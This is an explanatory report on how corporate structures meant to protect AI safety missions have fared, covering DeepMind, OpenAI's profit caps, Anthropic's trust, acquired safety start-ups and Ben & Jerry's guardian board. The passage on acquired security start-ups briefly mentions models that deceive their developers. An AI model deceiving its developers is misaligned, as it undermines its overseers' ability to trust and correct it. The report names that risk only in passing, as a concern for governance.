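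A lender's average loan size can be a misleading measure of how many poor people it serves. For example, a lender might have 1,000 poor customers with loans of $200 each. It adds 200 richer customers with loans of $2,000 each, and the profits from them let it reach another 500 poor people. Its average loan rises from $200 to $412. A second lender starts with the same 1,000 poor customers, drops 200 of them and takes on 107 richer ones, and its average loan also rises to $412. Only a count of poor customers distinguishes the two lenders, since the first now has 1,500 and the second has 800.

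The equivalent for an AI company is to count the people and computing power devoted to safety research, as well as its share of the budget. If that share falls from 20% to 5% while the company grows tenfold, the company still does two and a half times as much safety research. Whether that is enough depends on how much more dangerous its models have become.

The direction of the changes also helps show what drove them. If an organisation were responding only to new facts, some changes would cost it money, so a company whose every revision raised revenue would be much harder to defend. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, but it also held back Mythos for four months. OpenAI removed its profit caps, but it later paused its most valuable training.

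Alnoor Ebrahim, Battilana and Johanna Mair (2014) also distinguish hybrids whose customers are the people they mean to help, such as microfinance lenders, from hybrids that earn money from one group to help another. The first kind may lose sales if it ignores its beneficiaries. Most safety organisations are closer to the second kind, because the public that would benefit from safer AI isn't the customer. Findings of little mission drift in microfinance may therefore understate the risk for safety organisations.

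### DeepMind's attempts to stay independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London lab DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. To protect their mission, they secured promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology before selling the company to Google in January 2014, reportedly for £400 million. The board met once before Google replaced it, according to *AI Governance*, an article by the venture capital fund Variant.

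DeepMind's founders spent several years asking Google for more independence. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little to bargain with. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and its parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology and the computers.

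In 2016 DeepMind set up a more modest safeguard, a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise its health business, which handled British patients' records. This safeguard failed sooner, as the panel closed when Google absorbed the business.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026 he became chairman and handed leadership of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu. NDTV Profit reports that a safety researcher resigned that year because Google had licensed technology to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google replied that keeping users safe remained its top priority.

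The sale to Google gave DeepMind money and computing power that it might never have obtained alone. DeepMind used them for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose results anyone can use for free. It also still employs many safety researchers. But the founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed, and the protections they obtained depended on Google's willingness to honour them because nobody outside the deal could enforce them.

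### What became of safety start-ups that sold

Large security companies have bought several start-ups that test or protect AI systems. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024 and used its technology to build the AI Defense product. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera. The tools probably reached more businesses through these companies' sales teams than they would have through the start-ups alone. But the tools mostly provide protection that customers already wanted, by stopping attackers from manipulating chatbots or extracting private data. A network security company has little reason to extend the tools to address models that deceive their developers.

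AI developers sometimes want a company's staff more than its product. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, which made software for evaluating language models, and Humanloop closed its service the following month. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose open-source tool lets programmers attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. OpenAI said it would keep the tool open source, but a business that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's now relies on OpenAI to maintain the test.

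A rival can also hire away a company's staff without buying the company. Inflection was a public benefit corporation that promised to improve human well-being. In 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. Variant points out that the charter stayed with a company that had lost nearly everyone who could carry it out.

### How Ben & Jerry's guardians lost

Unlike most of these organisations, Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had independent directors with the power to resist. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to create a board of eleven, including nine independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could block uses of the brand that they thought betrayed its social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

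Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, treat the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's as the first case of self-appointed guardians with power to override investors. They know of only two others whose mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement stayed in place for two decades without open conflict. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

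In July 2021, under pressure from its independent directors, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, in order to end sales in the occupied territories. Israeli law did not let the licensee stop selling there while he continued to sell in Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell securities of Unilever, Ben & Jerry's parent company, and Unilever faced lawsuits in the United States and Israel. In June 2022, with the licensee's contract about to expire, Unilever settled with him by making him the owner of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

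Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The second claim is better supported than the first. Unilever lost nearly $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results and warned about rising costs, so the boycott can't account for all of the loss. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

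The independent directors lost their seats after Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

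The veto failed in 2022, while the directors were still in office, although Variant concludes that it worked and that the founders should have protected the directors' seats as well. The directors had a say over the brand, but Unilever could still transfer part of the business to someone else. A safety committee that can block a public release has the same weakness if managers can license the model privately to a partner.

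### Power that isn't in the charter

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much, but most legal scholars worry that they will do too little, because the people who supply a start-up's money or computers can put pressure on it without holding any votes. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Independence reduces a director's conflicts of interest, but independent directors may still lack the knowledge to judge a technical risk, since they depend on the managers they supervise for information.

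Weiss is especially doubtful about profit caps. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer may care more about selling it computing power, which a profit cap doesn't limit, than about its share of the profits. A cap can also make investors less patient. Suppose an investor's return can't exceed $100 million. Releasing a model now would bring in $100 million for certain, while a year of safety work would give a 60% chance of $300 million and a 40% chance of nothing. Without the cap, waiting is worth $180 million on average, so a patient investor would wait. With the cap, waiting is worth only $60 million on average, so the same investor would prefer to release now.

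*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company. If legal structure mattered much, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from DeepMind. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve tensions between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". Lévesque wrote the paper for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry.

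Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great risk to its business, while Google accepted a defence agreement without limits like those Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's founders made that choice without needing the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to intervene, so the contrast is better evidence that leaders matter than that governance structures do.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table includes Ben & Jerry's guardian board because it has the longest record. "Stopped" means the safeguard itself prevented or reversed a decision that would have made money.

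| Safeguard | Who can trigger it | Who can remove it | Has it stopped a profitable decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | The nonprofit's directors | The directors, subject to attorneys general | No lasting case at OpenAI, whose board reversed its dismissal of Altman within five days |
| Profit cap | Nobody: it applies once returns are high enough | The company and its investors, as at OpenAI in 2025 | No, because OpenAI abolished it before it took effect |
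| PBC charter | Directors, or stockholders with a large enough stake to sue | Usually a simple majority of shareholders | No known case, though it protects directors who choose to refuse a deal |
| Mission seat | One director, who can object, vote or resign | Whoever appoints the director, which Apollo has not disclosed | No known case |
| Outside trust | Trustees, by replacing directors | At Anthropic, all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes | No known case |
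| Guardian board | A majority of the independent directors | The owner, if the courts uphold Magnum's new bylaws | Yes, by the directors' account: a factory closure in 2008 |
| Founder votes | At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders | Mostly the founders themselves, by leaving | Not yet, though founders have refused profitable work as managers |
| Public commitments | The company | The company | Hard to prove: Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without ever publicly invoking it |
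| Regulators | Attorneys general, courts and legislatures | Lawmakers and higher courts | Yes: OpenAI's 2024 plan to end nonprofit control, and the sale of Hershey in 2002 |

Regulators' two clear successes were in disputes over who would own or control a company. A charitable trust that supports a school holds most of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate maker. When the trustees put the company up for sale in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the trustees abandoned it. This may not have helped the school. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that keeping control of Hershey cost the charity about $850 million. The attorney general also had a political reason to block the sale, because the office answers to voters and many of them worked at Hershey.

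Regulators can also restrict an industry too much. In October 2010 the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh imposed rules that almost ended microfinance lending there, after reports that debt had driven borrowers to suicide. The large lender SKS had listed its shares two months earlier. Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan later found that the loss of credit lowered wages and spending in rural areas.

Formal safeguards can also interfere with one another. Anthropic's trust, which is meant to check the founders, can elect a majority of the board. Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which helped her gain influence over who joins the board.

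Vacant board seats also matter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described the company's charter shortly before the listing. The trust could elect four of the seven directors but had left one seat vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could decide tied votes.

### The case for keeping them

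A safeguard that leaves no visible trace may still be working, as supporters can fairly argue, but an ineffective one could look the same. Managers who know that a committee will reject a plan may never propose it. Disputes at Ben & Jerry's stayed private for twenty years, so an outsider in 2015 would have known little about what the independent directors had prevented. Anthropic says its trust is meant for a few "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company, so the trust may go unused for years even if it works.

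Companies controlled by foundations provide better evidence. Variant cites research that found they earn about as much as comparable companies, take fewer risks and survive longer. Investors evidently will accept not having control. In most of these companies, though, the foundation wants profits to spend on charity, so it rarely has to choose between the business and the mission. For this reason, Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Novo Nordisk and Hershey should not reassure OpenAI's investors.

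Whether a company needs a special legal form depends partly on how its directors justify their decisions. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that Craigslist's founders had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, because the founders were openly protecting the site's culture rather than its value to shareholders. Weiss thinks such cases are rare, since directors of an ordinary company may spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay in the long run. A PBC helps most when the spending would not pay. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors felt bound to accept Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner, while a PBC's directors could have refused it.

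The strongest safeguard was OpenAI's origin as a charity, which gave two attorneys general the authority to intervene in 2025. They preserved the nonprofit's control. An ordinary start-up could have restructured without involving a public official.

### Proposed repairs

Variant recommends missions that a court could check, such as a promise to release no model before it passes a named safety test. A mission to "advance human well-being" commits a company to nothing. Variant also recommends giving an independent body a veto over particular actions, such as a sale or a dangerous release. It advises founders to attach the veto to a separate class of shares, because Delaware law doesn't let a company remove a class's rights without that class's consent. Morley and colleagues describe a weaker power at Anthropic, where the trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

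Few companies take even the easiest precaution, which is to require more than a simple majority to weaken the mission. Only four of the 19 US-listed public benefit corporations in a 2024 study cited by Variant did so, though most of the others protected other parts of their charters that way. Clauses like these also have to be worded thoroughly. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, needed a two-thirds vote to change its charter, but a court let it move to Nevada, which has different corporate law, by a simple majority because the clause didn't mention moving.

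Founders could add the stronger controls in stages, starting while they still own most of the company. As an investor, Variant stands to gain from that advice because it leaves early investors with fewer restrictions. A delayed control is also easy to cancel unless the founders write its date or trigger into the charter from the start.

None of this deals with employees who own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that companies have to consider everyone they pay in equity. They could pay safety staff more in cash, or make part of an award depend on the recipient remaining free to object. Either would cost more or make recruitment harder. Giving founders permanent control avoids pressure from other shareholders, but it also means nobody can correct a founder who is wrong, as Whitehead observes of SpaceX and other AI companies in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’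 control over the future*.

Stock listings may do a little to hold companies to their missions. In *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of the AI Now study, Lévesque expects listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give campaigners new tools. Campaigners can buy shares and propose resolutions. Investors can also sue if a listed company misleads them about its safety practices, which makes a false promise more expensive than when the company was private. But a shareholder who sues over a misleading promise usually seeks compensation for a fall in the share price, and a company can avoid such claims by promising less.

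Fried and Reiter point out that if one company's guardians make it abandon a dangerous but profitable project, a rival without guardians can take it up, perhaps with the same engineers. Better drafting can't prevent this. Fried and Reiter therefore expect little public benefit from guardians at one or two companies, and they doubt that many others will adopt guardians voluntarily.
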